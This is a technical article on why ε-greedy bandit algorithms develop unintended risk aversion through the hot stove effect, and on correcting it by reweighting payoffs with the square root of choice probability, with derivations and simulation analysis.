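# Reweighting and optimism bonuses as corrections for unintended risk preferences in bandit algorithms

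## Why choosing by past results distorts averages

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and learns about an option's reward only by choosing it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes an agent in a room of these machines with a fixed number of pulls. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) dates the study of bandit problems from a 1933 paper by Thompson. These problems arise wherever software has to act while it is still learning. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) mentions ad placement, website optimization and packet routing.

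Many bandit algorithms rank options by the average of their past rewards. That works well for a sample whose size was fixed in advance. But a bandit algorithm samples an option less after poor results, so an average lowered by bad luck tends to stay low. Options with variable rewards are more exposed to bad luck, so an algorithm can end up avoiding them even though nobody designed it to avoid risk. Researchers have proposed two corrections. One weights each reward according to the probability of the choice that produced it, and the other adds a bonus to the average of any option with little data.

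### Arms, payoffs and regret

Each option is an *arm*. In the set-up of Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, arm $a$ has a payoff distribution $F_a$ with expected payoff $\mu_a$, and the algorithm starts out with no information about either. In round $t$ it chooses an arm $a_t$ and receives a random payoff $r_t$ from that arm's distribution. It never finds out what the other arms would have paid. The choices and payoffs so far make up the *history*, and an algorithm is a rule that turns any history into a probability for each arm. The *choice probability* $\pi_a(t)$ is the probability, given the history, that the algorithm picks arm $a$ in round $t$. If $N_a(t)$ counts how often it has chosen arm $a$ up to round $t$, the *sample mean* of that arm is

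$$\hat\mu_a(t)=\frac{1}{N_a(t)}\sum_{s\le t,\;a_s=a} r_s .$$

The usual yardstick is *regret*, the expected payoff lost by not always choosing the best arm. Write $\Delta_a$ for the gap between the best arm's expected payoff and that of arm $a$. Over $T$ rounds the regret is

$$R_T=\sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

a formula that *Online Learning* (2018) derives for losses instead of payoffs. *Tied arms*, meaning arms that share the highest expected payoff, all have a gap of zero. So an algorithm could ignore one of two tied arms for ever and still have no regret at all, which is how a lopsided pattern of choices can coexist with excellent regret guarantees.

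*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that low regret is hard to achieve because the learner's decisions determine which payoffs it observes, and gathering information competes with earning. Suppose one arm always pays 0.4 and another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. An algorithm that tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher sample mean has a 40% chance of getting a zero from the better arm. If it does, it plays the 0.4 arm forever and earns on average 0.2 less per round than it could have. To avoid this, it must sometimes *explore* by choosing an arm that currently looks worse, rather than always *exploit* the arm that looks best.

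The simplest way to do both is the *ε-greedy* rule. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it picks the arm with the best sample mean, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an arm at random, the current leader included. With $K$ arms and a single leader, this gives

$$\pi_a(t)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } a \text{ has the best sample mean,}\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

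With two arms and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the algorithm chooses the leading arm with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, the algorithm keeps using a fixed share of its rounds on inferior arms. Haupt and Narayanan therefore shrink it over time, slowly enough that the exploration probabilities $\varepsilon_t$ add up to infinity, so exploration becomes rare but never stops. Most of their simulations of ε-greedy use $\varepsilon_t=1/t$. With two arms, this means that an arm that stays behind gets an average of about 3.7 exploratory pulls in the first thousand rounds and only about 3.5 more between round one thousand and round one million, so a bad early record can stand for a very long time.

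### The hot stove effect

An algorithm may have to choose between an arm that always pays zero and a variable arm with an expected payoff of zero (a *centred* arm). If the variable arm's first payoffs happen to be high, the algorithm keeps choosing it, and later payoffs, which are near zero on average, bring the sample mean back towards zero. If its first payoffs happen to be low, the algorithm mostly stops choosing it, so few new payoffs come in to correct the sample mean, which stays too low.

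Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The image comes from a Mark Twain epigraph in the University of Virginia's *The chapter epigraphs from Pudd'nhead Wilson's New Calendar*, about a cat that sits on a hot stove-lid and never again sits on a hot one, or on a cold one. Denrell and March argued that what looks like an ingrained dislike of risk or change in people and organizations may come from the ordinary habit of repeating what worked, which disfavors both risky and new options. They found that the bias weakens when learners adapt slowly, act imprecisely or recall their experience less reliably. But such learners are also more likely to persist with options that really are poor, and correcting a bandit algorithm involves the same trade-off.

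The evidence from people is mixed. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, in which managers who had worked at firms hit by bankruptcy or other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. But in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments with payoffs that shifted over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. The effect is less open to dispute in an algorithm because one can calculate what its rule will do.

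### Two draws, then ten more or one more

The early theory assumed that a learner drops an option altogether after a bad experience. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains when the learner merely samples the option less often. This result is the relevant one for ε-greedy, which never drops an arm completely.

His example has two periods and a single option, whose payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs and averages them. It draws ten more if the average is positive and one more if it is negative, then averages everything it has drawn.

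If the first two payoffs average +1, they sum to 2. Ten more draws follow, with an expected sum of zero, so the expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. If the first two payoffs average −1, only one more draw follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Both starts are equally likely, but the errors don't cancel because the later draws dilute the lucky start more than the unlucky one.

The exact size of the bias can be calculated from the expected first-period average, which is 0.564 when the average is positive and −0.564 when it is negative. A positive first-period average has a weight of 2/12 in the final average and so contributes 0.094, while a negative one has a weight of 2/3 and contributes −0.376. Each case occurs half the time, so the expected final average of an option whose true value is zero is −0.141, as Denrell reports.

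He also reports that 58.7% of final averages are negative. An exact calculation gives 58.5%. About 37% of averages that start positive end up negative, while about 20% of those that start negative end up positive.

For $k$ first draws, a cut-off $c$, and second samples of size $h$ above the cut-off and $l$ below it, Denrell derives a formula equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x_2]=-\left(\frac{k}{k+l}-\frac{k}{k+h}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi k}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

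where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs and $\bar x_2$ is the final average. The first bracket is the weight that the first-period average keeps after a bad start, minus the weight it keeps after a good one. If $h=l$ the bias is zero, because the learner then takes the same number of draws whatever happens. If the learner samples *more* after a bad start ($h<l$), the bias turns positive.

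For bandit algorithms the important letter is $\sigma$. With the cut-off at zero the exponential factor equals 1 and the bias is proportional to the standard deviation: −0.141 when $\sigma=1$, −0.705 when $\sigma=5$, and nothing at all for an option that always pays the same. With any other cut-off, variance counts for even more. If the learner cuts its sampling only when the first average falls below −1, the bias is −0.052 for $\sigma=1$ and −0.678 for $\sigma=5$, thirteen times as large, since a steady option rarely falls that low by chance and a volatile one often does. The share of negative averages, by contrast, does not depend on $\sigma$ when the cut-off is zero. Multiplying every payoff by five changes no signs. (Denrell's figure for $\sigma=5$ is 58.3%, and the small difference from 58.7% looks like simulation noise.)

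None of this depends on the normal distribution or on a two-level rule. Let $n(\bar x_1)$ be the size of the second sample as a function of the first average $\bar x_1$, and let $u$ be the true expected payoff. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x_2]=u+\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar x_1,\;\frac{k}{k+n(\bar x_1)}\right).$$

The fraction is the weight of the first-period average in the final average. If better starts lead to larger second samples, high first averages get low weights, so the covariance is negative and the final average is too low in expectation. Denrell's printed proof omits the factor $k$, which affects the size of the covariance term but not its sign. He also proves that more than half of final averages fall below the expected payoff if the payoff distribution is symmetric with a single peak, and that the negative bias persists for learners who give recent payoffs more weight. The bias in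 a sample mean disappears with enough further sampling, because the mean converges to the expected payoff.

Most learners underestimate their options even when they allow for how few observations they have, which a plain average does not do. Denrell showed this with Bayesian learners, who start with a correct prior distribution over the options' values and update it by the rules of probability. Their beliefs are right on average, because a rational belief already includes every change that its holder could predict. The expected belief after the second period therefore equals the belief after the first, and the average over all learners equals the mean of the prior. In his illustration, the options' true values are normally distributed around zero with variance 1, and the learners follow the same rule of ten more draws or one more. With payoff noise of variance 1, 53.4% of them end up with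 a negative belief, although all of them know that only half of the options have negative values. Denrell gives 57.7% for a noise variance of 5, but that figure matches a standard deviation of 5, and a variance of 5 gives 55.9%.

Bayesian updating removes the bias from the average belief across learners, even though pessimists still outnumber optimists. The pessimists have seen little data, so their beliefs stay close to the prior and are only slightly wrong. The optimists hold more extreme beliefs, which offset the pessimists' errors in the average.

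### Bias, lopsided choices and a taste for safety

Low estimates do not by themselves make an algorithm favor safe options. Two arms with identical distributions can both have sample means that run low, and by symmetry ε-greedy still chooses them equally often. Choices can also stay lopsided after the estimates become accurate, because ε-greedy's preference depends only on which sample mean is higher. It favors a fixed payoff of zero over a variable arm just as strongly when the variable arm's sample mean is −0.001 as when it is −1. Haupt and Narayanan prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of choosing the fixed arm approaches one.

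Even a well-designed learner can make lopsided choices. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) showed that a decision maker who cares only about expected payoff, and who follows an optimal learning policy, may still learn to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble of equal expected value. If the gamble is instead negatively skewed, with frequent small gains and rare large losses, the decision maker can become risk-seeking. For example, an arm that pays 1/3 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1 has an expected payoff of zero, but there is a 59% chance that the first five draws include no loss and the arm looks better than it is. Denrell's model also implies that people take more risks when they can see the payoffs they passed up, as one would expect if missing information is the cause.

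Risk aversion ordinarily means a preference, which *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (2019) defines as a tendency to accept a lower expected value in return for less risk. Its example is turning down an even chance of winning $1,100 or losing $1,000, a bet worth $50 on average. Engineers can build such a preference into a bandit algorithm on purpose. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) covers algorithms that score an arm by, for instance, its mean minus $\lambda$ times its variance, or by the average of its worst outcomes. Under the first rule, if $\lambda$ is positive, an arm that yields +1 or −1 with equal chance scores $-\lambda$, and an arm that always yields 0 scores 0. More data only confirms that ranking, because the variable arm is worse by the designer's own standard. ε-greedy, however, has no variance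 term. *Emergent risk aversion* is a tendency, not written into the algorithm by anyone, to choose the less variable of two arms with equal expected payoff.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, pose the problem with two levers. Lever A always pays 0, and lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. They ask how likely the algorithm is to pull each lever after $t$ rounds. They use *second-order stochastic dominance* to say which lever is riskier. Distribution $F$ dominates $F'$ if $\int u\,dF\ge\int u\,dF'$ for every function $u$ that is concave and never decreases, with strict inequality for at least one such $u$. If $u$ is the satisfaction a person gets from a payoff, "never decreases" means that more money is never worse, and "concave" means that a loss hurts at least as much as an equal gain helps. So $F$ dominates $F'$ if every such person likes it at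 least as well as $F'$ and at least one likes it more. Lever A dominates lever B, and the inequality is strict for $u(x)=\min(x,0)$, for example, where A is worth 0 and B is worth −1/2.

Dominance is a stricter requirement than lower variance. The arm that pays 1/3 or −3 has a variance of 1. An arm that pays 1.2 or −1.2 with equal chance has the same expected payoff but a variance of 1.44. A person who cares only about losses greater than 2 would still choose the second arm, so neither arm dominates the other.

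With that in place, the definitions in Haupt and Narayanan's 2026 draft are as follows.

- An algorithm is *risk-neutral* if, for any arms with $\mu_a=\mu_{a'}$, $\lim_{t\to\infty}P[a_t=a]=\lim_{t\to\infty}P[a_t=a']$.
- It is *risk-averse* if, for any arms with $\mu_a=\mu_{a'}$ where $F_a$ dominates $F_{a'}$, $\lim_{t\to\infty}P[a_t=a]>\lim_{t\to\infty}P[a_t=a']$.
- It is *perfectly risk-averse* if $\lim_{t\to\infty}P[a_t=a]=1$ whenever arm $a$ beats each other arm, either by a higher expected payoff or by dominance.

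The 2022 version prints the dominance sign in the definition of risk-averse the wrong way round.

These definitions are narrower than the everyday meaning. They compare only arms with equal expected payoff, and only in the long run, so an algorithm can count as risk-averse without giving up any expected payoff in the limit. If an algorithm learns to avoid inferior arms, its probability of choosing each of them tends to zero, so the strict inequality in the definition of risk-averse can hold only between arms tied for the highest expected payoff.

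The probabilities are also taken over many runs of the whole process. An algorithm that permanently settled on lever A in half of its runs and on lever B in the other half would be risk-neutral by this definition, although no single run would be balanced between the two.

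## An ε-greedy learner choosing between a fixed and a variable payoff

In the simplest case that Haupt and Narayanan study, one arm always pays 0 and the other pays a random amount drawn from a distribution symmetric around 0. Both arms have the same expected payoff, but ε-greedy ends up choosing the fixed arm almost all the time. Haupt and Narayanan published this result in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2024 and revised the paper in January 2026.

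### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions about exploration:

$$\varepsilon_t\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t=\infty .$$

It also assumes that one arm always pays 0 and beats every other arm, either by a higher expected payoff or by dominance, and that the other arms have continuous, symmetric distributions. Under these conditions, ε-greedy is perfectly risk-averse, meaning its probability of choosing the fixed arm tends to one.

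The two exploration conditions are standard, and under them exploration becomes rare but never stops. The word "continuous" excludes arms like the lever that pays 1 or −1, but Haupt and Narayanan note that the result holds for that lever too.

The proof first reduces the problem to two arms with equal expected payoffs. It can ignore arms with lower expected payoffs because the algorithm keeps trying every arm, so the sample means approach the true values and an inferior arm rarely has the highest sample mean. It needs to consider only one tied rival to the fixed arm because, if the probability that each of several rivals beats the fixed arm tends to zero, so does the probability that any of them does. The proof can set the shared expected payoff to 0 because adding a constant to every payoff raises all the sample means equally and leaves the algorithm's choices unchanged.

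### The advantage walk

Let $X_t$ be the sum of all the payoffs that the variable arm has produced up to round $t$. Its sample mean has the same sign as $X_t$, and the fixed arm's sample mean is always 0, so the variable arm leads when $X_t$ is positive and trails when it is negative. Haupt and Narayanan call $X_t$ the *advantage walk*. In each round the walk either stays where it is or moves by a new payoff, and it moves with probability

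$$\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon_t/2 & \text{if } X_t>0,\\ 1/2 & \text{if } X_t=0,\\ \varepsilon_t/2 & \text{if } X_t<0.\end{cases}$$

The payoffs average zero, so the walk has no tendency to drift up or down, but how often it moves depends on whether it is above or below zero. With a constant ε of 0.1, it moves in 19 rounds out of 20 while above zero and in one round out of 20 while below.

With $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ the slowdown, which is again the hot stove effect, is far more severe. If the variable arm is behind at round $t$, there is about an even chance that the algorithm will not pull it again before round $4t$, so an arm that is behind at round 1,000 is quite likely to have the same sample mean at round 4,000. The next pull is as likely to lower the arm's total as to raise it.

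Exploration weakens the effect, so it is strongest in a purely greedy algorithm, where ε is zero. This algorithm plays the variable arm as long as the total is positive. Because the total is a random walk without drift, it is certain to fall below zero eventually, and the algorithm never plays the arm after that.

With exploration the walk can come back up, so the proof needs to know how long it stays on each side. A classical result of Sparre Andersen answers this. If a walk starts at zero and takes symmetric, continuous steps, the probability that it stays positive through its first $n$ steps is

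$$\binom{2n}{n}2^{-2n}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}},$$

which gives 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and 35/128 for the first four values of $n$. As *On the first positive position of a random walker* (2025) points out, the formula is the same whatever the step distribution. By symmetry it also gives the probability of staying negative.

Haupt and Narayanan then argue in two steps. First, the time since the walk last crossed zero grows without limit. Second, a stay above zero rarely lasts that long, so the walk is unlikely to be above zero. The second step has a gap because long stays below zero are also rare, and the printed bound omits them. The same reasoning would imply that the variable arm almost never leads when ε is constant, which is false.

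The probability that the walk is above zero can be estimated by comparing long stays on each side. Suppose ε is constant at 0.1 and the last crossing was 1,000 rounds ago. If the walk has been above zero since then, it has taken about 950 steps, and the chance of a stay that long is about 1.8%. If it has been below zero, it has taken about 50 steps, and the chance is about 8%. The odds are therefore roughly 1.8 to 8, which gives a probability of about 19% that the walk is above zero. With a smaller ε, the walk takes fewer steps below zero in the same 1,000 rounds, so long stays there become more common while long stays above zero remain as rare as before. The probability of being above zero therefore shrinks towards zero, consistent with the theorem.

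For $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ and payoffs that cannot exceed some limit, there is also a direct argument. If the variable arm leads at round $t$, its total must have climbed above zero at some earlier round $s$ and stayed there. The climb requires an exploratory pull, which has a probability of at most $1/(2s)$. Staying above zero for the remaining rounds has a probability of order $1/\sqrt{t-s}$. Summing over all $s$ gives a bound of order $\log t/\sqrt{t}$, which goes to zero. (Runs in which the total has been positive from the start add only a term of order $1/\sqrt t$.)

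Because the exploration probabilities sum to infinity, the walk keeps crossing zero and the variable arm keeps regaining the lead from the fixed arm. But the probability that the variable arm leads at a given round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Haupt and Narayanan add that when a third arm is better than both the fixed and the variable arm, the probability that the algorithm picks the fixed arm, given that it picks one of the two inferior arms, approaches one. This can't be right for every exploration schedule. If $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks slowly, for example as $1/\sqrt t$, the best arm leads so reliably that nearly all pulls of the other two are exploratory, and exploration picks those two equally often.

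### A calculation for constant exploration

Theorem 1 does not apply to an algorithm that keeps ε constant, but a known limit from probability theory does. The calculation below is based on that limit and does not appear in Haupt and Narayanan's paper.

Let $s_+$ be the standard deviation of the walk's movement per round when it is above zero, and $s_-$ the same below zero. Keilson and Wellner (1978), in *Oscillating Brownian Motion*, studied the continuous version of such a walk, a random motion that changes its variance each time it crosses zero. If it starts at zero, the probability of finding it above zero is

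$$\theta=\frac{s_-}{s_++s_-}.$$

The payoffs average zero, so the walk's expected position stays at zero. Its typical distance from zero is proportional to $s_+$ when it is above zero and to $s_-$ when it is below. The contributions from the two sides cancel only if $\theta s_+=(1-\theta)s_-$, and solving for $\theta$ gives the formula. The walk must be on the fast side less often because it moves farther from zero there.

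In a given round, the walk moves with probability $\pi$, the choice probability of the variable arm. If payoffs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance per round is $\pi\sigma^2$. So $s_+=\sigma\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}$ and $s_-=\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. With ε = 0.1 these are $0.975\sigma$ and $0.224\sigma$, and

$$\theta=\frac{0.224}{0.975+0.224}\approx 0.187 .$$

This is the same 19% that came out of comparing the stays. The algorithm also explores, so it chooses the variable arm slightly more often than the arm leads:

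$$0.187\times 0.95+0.813\times 0.05\approx 0.218 .$$

In general, this choice probability simplifies to $\sqrt{(\varepsilon/2)(1-\varepsilon/2)}$. It is 43% for ε = 0.5, 22% for ε = 0.1, 7% for ε = 0.01 and 2% for ε = 0.001. A designer who reduces exploration so that the algorithm chooses inferior arms less often therefore also makes it more averse to the variable arm.

The standard deviation $\sigma$ has dropped out of the formula, so when the alternative is a fixed arm, ε-greedy avoids an arm that pays ±0.01 just as much in the long run as one that pays ±100. The avoidance depends only on the variable arm being able to produce unlucky payoffs when the fixed arm can't. An ordinary dislike of risk would be mild at ±0.01 and strong at ±100.

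The 19% is an average over many runs, and the share in a single run can be very different. Keilson and Wellner show that the share of time spent above zero remains random even as a run gets longer, with mean $\theta$ and variance $\theta(1-\theta)/2$. For ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 28 percentage points. *On occupation times of one-dimensional diffusions* (2019) derives the same mean by a different method. Lejay and Pigato (2017), in *Statistical estimation of the Oscillating Brownian Motion*, observe that many paths spend most of their time on one side of zero.

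The restated distribution implies that the variable arm leads less than 5% of the time in half of all long runs, and less than 1% of the time in about a quarter. But in about one run in seven it leads more than half the time, and an engineer who watched only such a run would conclude that the algorithm is risk-seeking.

The formula describes a continuous process, whereas a bandit algorithm moves in jumps. Keilson and Wellner proved that the discrete walk approaches the continuous one when the steps are +1 or −1 and the walk sometimes stays in place below zero, which is very nearly the case of the two levers. They could not prove it for more general steps. Peigné and Vo (2023), in *A functional limit theorem for lattice oscillating random walk*, proved it for whole-number steps with mean zero, under some technical conditions. Their expression for the limiting probability is more complicated,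 but by the balance argument it must reduce to the same ratio. Neither proof formally covers continuous payoffs, so the 19% for those payoffs relies on the balance argument and the comparison of stays.

The same calculation also shows how to change the preference. Suppose that the algorithm divides each payoff of the variable arm by $\pi^\alpha$ before adding it to the total, where $\pi$ is the arm's choice probability in the round that produced the payoff. The walk still moves with probability $\pi$, but each move is now larger by a factor of $1/\pi^\alpha$, so the variance per round becomes $\sigma^2\pi^{1-2\alpha}$. Write $\pi_+=1-\varepsilon/2$ and $\pi_-=\varepsilon/2$ for the choice probabilities above and below zero. Then the probability that the variable arm leads is

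$$\theta_\alpha=\frac{\pi_-^{1/2-\alpha}}{\pi_+^{1/2-\alpha}+\pi_-^{1/2-\alpha}} .$$

Ordinary ε-greedy has $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=1/2$ the exponents vanish and the probability is one half, and for any larger $\alpha$ the preference reverses.

### Simulations beyond the theorem

Haupt and Narayanan ran ε-greedy on five sets of arms, with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ and 100 independent runs per set. A 90% confidence interval around a share of one half therefore extends about 8 percentage points either way, so the plots can show only strong preferences. In the table, $U[a,b]$ is a payoff equally likely to fall anywhere between $a$ and $b$. According to the captions in an earlier version of the paper, every set also included an arm with a constant payoff of −1, which the table omits.

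| Arms | What ε-greedy chose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0; $U[-0.5,0.5]$; $U[-1,1]$ | The fixed arm, almost always, after a short time | Theorem 1 applies |
| 10; exponential with mean 10 | The fixed arm, most of the time | Simulation only |
| 0.5; $U[-1,2]$ | The fixed arm, most of the time | Follows from Theorem 1 |
| $U[-0.25,0.25]$; $U[-0.5,0.5]$; $U[-1,1]$ | The steadiest arm most often and the most variable least often | Simulation only |
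| 0; $U[-1,1.2]$ | The fixed arm, still more than half the time after 1,000 rounds | Delay: simulation only. Eventual switch to the better arm: proof |

Haupt and Narayanan's proof covers the third case, in which both arms have a mean of 0.5, although they present it as lying outside the theorem. Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff changes none of the algorithm's choices and turns the arms into 0 and $U[-1.5,1.5]$.

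The exponential case is outside the theorem because the distribution is asymmetric and has a heavier upper tail than the model allows. The paper's discussion of Theorem 1 says that risk aversion is no longer perfect without symmetry, but its report on the simulation calls the behavior perfectly risk-averse. The theory favors the second statement. *Universal First-passage Properties of Discrete-time Random Walks and Levy Flights* (2009) explains that with asymmetric steps the chances of staying above and below zero differ. But for whole-number steps with mean zero and finite variance, Peigné and Vo list the classical result that both chances still fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, whether or not the steps are symmetric. If the same is true for exponential payoffs, the comparison of stays still holds with different constants, and the variable arm's share still goes to zero.

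The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper gives the exponential arm a "rate" of 10, which in the usual notation means an average payoff of 0.1. The comparison with a fixed payoff of 10 makes sense only if the average is also 10, and with an average of 0.1 the result would be trivial. Even with the right average, the skew helps the fixed arm early on, since 63% of exponential payoffs fall below their mean. A harder test would be an arm with frequent small gains and rare large losses, which tends to look good at first, but none of the five sets contains one.

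In the fourth case no arm is fixed, and the algorithm shows a clear but incomplete preference for steadier arms. This is to be expected, because even the steadiest arm can start badly, and the algorithm may then settle on a more variable one for a long time. By symmetry, two arms with identical distributions would be chosen equally often on average, so a small difference in spread can hardly produce an absolute preference. The steadier arm probably still does better because its bad starts are less severe. Its sample mean gets stuck only slightly below zero, and a more variable leader's sample mean can easily fall below that level, which puts the steadier arm back in the lead. Haupt and Narayanan offer no theorem for this case, although it is probably the most common one in practice, since few options pay exactly the same amount every time.

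The last case matters most for earnings, because the variable arm $U[-1,1.2]$ has an expected payoff of 0.1 and is strictly better than the fixed arm. Haupt and Narayanan prove in Lemma 1 that ε-greedy eventually chooses the variable arm almost always. But after 1,000 rounds it still chooses the fixed arm more than half the time, so it misses more than half of the 0.1 per round it could gain. They warn that a similar algorithm used in lending could keep rejecting applicants who are more likely to repay.

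The advantage walk explains the delay. It now drifts upward, but the drift is small compared with the standard deviation of a single payoff, which is 0.64. Sparre Andersen's theory implies that if the algorithm pulled only the variable arm, the walk would have only about a 20% chance of staying positive forever. In the other 80% of cases it falls below zero at some point, usually early, and then the arm can recover only through exploratory pulls, which are very rare when $\varepsilon_t=1/t$.

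## Dividing payoffs by the square root of the choice probability

Plain ε-greedy avoids the variable arm because that arm's running total moves in almost every round while it is above zero and hardly ever while it is below. Haupt and Narayanan correct for this by making the rare moves larger. Their *Reweighted ε-greedy* explores in the same way as before, but it divides each payoff by the square root of the choice probability that the arm had in the round that produced it. It then ranks the arms by

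$$\hat\mu^{\,r}_a(t)=\frac{1}{N_a(t)}\sum_{s\le t,\;a_s=a}\frac{r_s}{\sqrt{\pi_a(s)}} .$$

In the lending example, a loan's outcome gets a large weight if the lender currently favors rejection and grants the loan only as an experiment, and a weight close to one if the lender already favors approval.

### Why the square root is the right power

Take again a fixed arm that pays 0 and a centred variable arm whose payoffs have standard deviation $\sigma$. As before, the variable arm leads exactly when its total, now weighted,

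$$Y_t=\sum_{s\le t,\;a_s=a}\frac{r_s}{\sqrt{\pi_a(s)}}$$

is positive. The total moves with probability $\pi$, and each move is now $r/\sqrt\pi$, so the variance per round, given the history, is

$$\pi\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\pi}=\sigma^2 ,$$

whatever $\pi$ is. With ε = 0.02 and payoffs of ±1, for example, the total moves in 99% of rounds when it is above zero, by 1.005 each time. Below zero it moves in only 1% of rounds, but by 10 each time. The variance per round is 1 on both sides, so the total no longer slows down below zero. Dividing by $\sqrt\pi$ is the case $\alpha=1/2$ in the formula for the oscillating walk. Statisticians use similar square-root weights to steady the variance of estimates from bandit data, as *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) explains.

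Haupt and Narayanan's Theorem 2 states that Reweighted ε-greedy is risk-neutral for two centred arms, one of them fixed, if exploration is high enough. All versions of the theorem print the exploration rate as $\varepsilon_t=t^{1/2+\kappa}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2. That can't be right, because it exceeds 1 from the second round on and ε is a probability. The rate must be

$$\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/2+\kappa},$$

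which is how Proposition 2 in an earlier version of the paper has it. The simulations use $t^{-0.49}$, which corresponds to $\kappa=0.01$.

The proof rests on a central limit theorem for martingales, which are processes whose expected next value, given the past, equals their current value. $Y_t$ is a martingale because the payoffs average zero and the algorithm sets each weight before it sees the payoff. Its conditional variances add up to exactly $\sigma^2t$. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) notes that stable conditional variances are nearly enough for such a theorem.

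The last step is to check that no single payoff dominates the total. The largest possible weight is $\sqrt{2/\varepsilon_t}$, which grows more slowly than $t^{1/4}$ under the corrected rate, while the total is typically of size $\sigma\sqrt t$, so each payoff becomes negligible next to the total. The printed proof has the wrong exponents in this step, but the conclusion holds. Therefore $Y_t/\sqrt t$ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The probability of choosing each arm then tends to one half.

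The score is still not a good estimate of the arm's expected payoff. Haupt and Narayanan stress that it stays biased, and that making the variance equal conflicts with removing the bias. Even for a centred arm, the expected score is too low in any finite run. The weighted total averages zero, but the score divides it by the number of pulls, which is larger after good luck. For example, a total of +30 over 900 pulls gives a score of 0.03, while a total of −30 over 100 pulls gives −0.3. The choice between the two arms depends only on the sign of the score, and positive and negative scores are equally common.

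### How much exploration it takes

Over 10,000 rounds, the schedule $\varepsilon_t=t^{-0.49}$ forces about 214 random choices, compared with about 10 for $\varepsilon_t=1/t$. Over a million rounds, the figures are about 2,250 and 14.

Haupt and Narayanan also simulated the reweighted algorithm with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, on a fixed payoff of 0 and a variable payoff from $U[-1,1]$, and found that risk aversion returned. The variance per round is still $\sigma^2$, as it is under any schedule, but the last step of the proof fails. The weight on an exploratory payoff is now $\sqrt{2t}$, so a single payoff of one standard deviation moves the total by $1.41\,\sigma\sqrt t$, which is more than the total's typical size of $\sigma\sqrt t$.

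The total then falls in small steps to just below zero. It stays there, often for several times as many rounds as have already passed, until a single exploratory payoff moves it far up or far down. The total can still average zero because the rare positive totals are large and the frequent negative ones are smaller. For payoffs of ±1, a rough calculation that treats the total as a continuous process above zero and as a series of jumps below puts the variable arm in the lead about 30% of the time. Under plain ε-greedy with the same schedule, that share goes to zero. Reweighting therefore reduces the unintended risk aversion here but does not eliminate it.

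The same reasoning shows that the theorem requires more exploration than its proof needs. Relative to the typical total, a payoff of one standard deviation from the neglected arm has size $\sqrt{2/(t\varepsilon_t)}$. This shrinks to zero whenever $t\varepsilon_t$ grows without limit, so any schedule $t^{-c}$ with $c<1$ eventually leads to risk neutrality. The following figures for two arms, which follow from the formulas above but do not appear in the paper, show how long this can take.

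| Schedule | Random choices in 10,000 rounds | One exploratory payoff relative to the typical total at round 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1/t$ | 10 | 1.41 |
| $t^{-0.9}$ | 16 | 0.89 |
| $t^{-0.7}$ | 50 | 0.36 |
| $t^{-0.49}$ | 214 | 0.14 |

At round 10,000, the schedule $t^{-0.9}$ is still much closer to $1/t$ than to the conditions under which the normal approximation works. A schedule like $t^{-0.7}$ might be a reasonable compromise, but Haupt and Narayanan tested only the two extremes.

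### What exploration costs when the arms differ

Exploration costs nothing between tied arms, but it does when one arm is worse. With two arms, the algorithm picks the inferior one with probability at least $\varepsilon_t/2$ in every round, however much it has already learned. If the gap in expected payoff is $\Delta$, the regret is therefore at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;\approx\;\frac{\Delta\,T^{1/2+\kappa}}{1+2\kappa}.$$

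For $\kappa=0.01$ this is about $107\Delta$ after 10,000 rounds, compared with $4.9\Delta$ for $\varepsilon_t=1/t$. If the gap $\Delta$ is 0.1, the loss is about 10.7 instead of 0.5.

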